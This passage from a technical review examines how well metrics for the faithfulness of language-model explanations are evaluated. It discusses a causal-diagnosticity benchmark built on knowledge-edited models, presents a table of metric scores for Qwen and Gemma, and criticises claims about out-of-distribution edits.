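Models trained with planted shortcuts can also be used to check a faithfulness test. The tester gives the test one explanation that names the planted token and another that names an irrelevant word, and a good test should score the first higher. But planted shortcuts avoid much of the problem of unnatural inputs, because the model saw the planted token in training and deleting it restores the original, natural text. A comprehensiveness test could therefore do well here and still fail on ordinary reviews, where deleting an important word leaves an unnatural sentence. A planted cue is also simpler than most reasons a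 free-text explanation might give.

### Changing what a model knows

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, which covers free-text explanations, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) change a fact instead of planting a token. They make two versions of a language model that give the same answer for different reasons. One version learns that the singer Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer, so both should answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" correctly gives the first version's reason but not the second's.

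They give both explanations to one version of the model and apply a faithfulness metric, a rule that scores how faithful an explanation is. Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which the metric gives the true explanation the higher score, with ties counting as half:

D = (1/n) Σ dᵢ

Here n is the number of pairs, and dᵢ is 1 if the true explanation scores higher, 0.5 if the scores are equal, and 0 if the false one scores higher. A metric that scores the true explanation higher in six of ten pairs and ties in two has a D of 0.7. Random scores would give 0.5.

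The benchmark has four tasks:

- **Fact-checking:** the model answers yes/no questions like the one about Rihanna.
- **Analogy:** the model completes comparisons such as Athens is to Greece as Paris is to France. One version learns that Lyon is the capital of France, so it can use only the fact that Paris is a French city.
- **Object counting:** the model counts the fruits among an apple, a dog and a grape. One version learns that the dog is a fruit and the apple is an animal, which leaves the total at two.
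- **Multi-step reasoning:** the model combines several facts, for instance to decide whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood. Eastwood has seven in both versions, while Baldwin has three in one and four in the other.

Most of the metrics edit a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before it answers. Early answering keeps only the first third of the trace, and the filler tokens metric replaces every character with three dots. In the adding mistakes metric, a helper model swaps a word for its opposite so that the text no longer makes sense. The score for all three is the fall in the probability of the model's original answer, so a fall from 0.96 to 0.05 gives the explanation a score of 0.91.

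Rewording a faithful explanation should not change the answer, so the paraphrasing test uses the opposite rule, and its score is 1 minus the fall in probability. CC-SHAP uses Shapley values to compare how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation.

The table gives the diagnosticity of each metric for two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Metric | Model | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-step |
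|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Qwen | 0.756 | 0.534 | 0.566 | 0.468 |
| Early answering | Gemma | 0.838 | 0.859 | 0.724 | 0.435 |
| Filler tokens | Qwen | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
| Filler tokens | Gemma | 0.893 | 0.810 | 0.843 | 0.585 |
| Adding mistakes | Qwen | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.614 | 0.542 |
| Adding mistakes | Gemma | 0.427 | 0.639 | 0.579 | 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | Qwen | 0.556 | 0.535 | 0.425 | 0.448 |
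| Paraphrasing | Gemma | 0.525 | 0.430 | 0.385 | 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP on reasoning traces | Qwen | 0.559 | 0.318 | 0.539 | 0.442 |
| CC-SHAP on reasoning traces | Gemma | 0.598 | 0.939 | 0.506 | 0.488 |
| CC-SHAP on explanations after the answer | Qwen | 0.554 | 0.345 | 0.551 | 0.438 |
| CC-SHAP on explanations after the answer | Gemma | 0.540 | 0.898 | 0.466 | 0.658 |

Filler tokens did best overall and were the only metric to beat chance significantly on every task with both models. Several other scores are near or below 0.5.

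### The zero for word insertion

In an earlier version of the paper, Zaman and Srivastava also evaluated the insertion test, using random adjectives and adverbs, and reported a diagnosticity of 0.000 on every task. These scores may reflect ties, because the formula in that version gave no credit for them. The insertion test returns only "faithful" or "unfaithful", so a true and a false explanation often receive the same verdict. If every pair tied, the earlier formula would give 0 and the later one 0.5.

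The published version leaves out the insertion test because the benchmark does not suit it. In this test, the model writes a new explanation after the insertion, so the researchers' prepared pair of explanations no longer applies. The zero is therefore not evidence against word insertion, and the benchmark cannot show whether naturalness filters or placebos improve the test.

### Whether avoiding odd text improves a metric

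Zaman and Srivastava conclude that researchers should develop metrics that do not rely on out-of-distribution edits. Their best evidence comes from two changes to the metrics. When they replaced the whole trace with a single group of three dots, instead of three dots per character, Qwen's fact-checking score rose from 0.828 to 0.948 and Gemma's multi-step score rose from 0.585 to 0.765. They also changed early answering to cut the text at more grammatical places, which brought the two models' scores closer together on three tasks but further apart on analogies.

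The ranking of the metrics does not fit this account well. A row of dots is not natural reasoning, yet it gave the best results, while fluent paraphrases gave some of the worst. The earlier version of the paper recommended paraphrasing to avoid unnatural text, and there paraphrasing scored 0.609 and 0.581 on counting, compared with 0.425 and 0.385 in the published version. According to the published paper, results depend heavily on whether a metric counts only falls in probability or changes in either direction, which may explain some of the difference.

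Replacing dots with rarer symbols also made little difference. With a single group of symbols, Qwen scored exactly 0.948 on fact-checking whether the researchers used dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs or pilcrows (¶). The formula explains why. Let z_true and z_false be the model's confidence in its answer after the true and the false explanation, and let z′ be its confidence after the filler. The difference between the two scores is:

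(z_true − z′) − (z_false − z′) = z_true − z_false

The filler leaves the same prompt for both explanations, so z′ cancels out as long as the model's original answer is the same with both. The explanation that makes the model more confident then scores better, however odd the filler is. In this respect the filler works like a perfectly matched placebo. With three dots per character, explanations of different lengths leave different prompts, so the cancellation is less exact. The improvement from the shorter filler may therefore come from better matching rather than more natural text.

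The scoring rule also affects the results. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer flipped, the filler metric's fact-checking score for Qwen was 0.500. Measuring the change in probability raised it to 0.828, although the edited text was equally odd both times.

Paraphrasing has faults of its own that could explain its low scores. A good paraphrase preserves the meaning of an explanation whether it is true or false, so the answer may stay the same in both cases. The helper model also did more than reword in at least one example, where it added a conclusion that stated the answer to the question. CC-SHAP's scores on analogies are also hard to attribute to odd text, since the same procedure gave 0.318 for Qwen and 0.939 for Gemma.

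### The benchmark's own unusual inputs

The benchmark has a similar weakness, because it changes a model's knowledge mainly by in-context editing. This means putting a new fact in the prompt, often one that contradicts the model's training, and instructing the model to acknowledge it and use it in its answer. A prompt stating that Rihanna is a researcher is itself an unusual input, and it remains in place throughout the test.

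It also makes the true explanation easy to recognise, since it repeats a statement from the prompt while the false one usually contradicts that statement. A model may be more confident after the true explanation simply because the text is consistent. A metric could then score well by detecting agreement with the prompt, without measuring how the model reached its answer.

Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the changes had worked by comparing the perplexity of the two explanations, expecting the true one to have lower perplexity. It did for nearly all fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogies, and they call the analogy results unreliable. The check also depends on perplexity, so it may confirm that the model recognises the new statement without confirming that the model reasons from it.

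They also tried MEMIT, which changes the model's weights instead of the prompt. On counting, MEMIT's changes passed the perplexity check more often than in-context editing did, yet Qwen's filler score fell from 0.630 to 0.496. On analogies, it rose from 0.561 to 0.768. The fact-checking score fell to 0.498, but MEMIT often failed to change the model's knowledge there, so that result is weak evidence about the metric.

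The explanations in the main experiments were also artificial, because the researchers wrote them to mention the changed facts. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, paraphrasing became the best metric overall, with scores from 0.510 to 0.670, and filler tokens fell to between 0.485 and 0.528. However, Qwen's explanations often left out the changed facts, so it is less certain which explanation in each pair was true.

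These experiments do not isolate odd text as the cause of poor diagnosticity. The metrics also differ in how much they remove, how they compute the score and how well the edited prompts match, and their ranking changes with the source of the explanations. A cleaner experiment would vary only the oddness of the edited text, keeping its length, the metric and the scoring rule fixed. The comparison of filler symbols comes closest, but with a single group of symbols the formula largely cancels any effect of oddness.

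*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) presents activation patching, which copies a model's internal activations from one run into another, as a way to avoid unnatural, out-of-distribution inputs. The study applied the method to models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Patching needs its own controls, though, because combining parts of natural internal states can produce an unnatural one, as Grant and colleagues showed.
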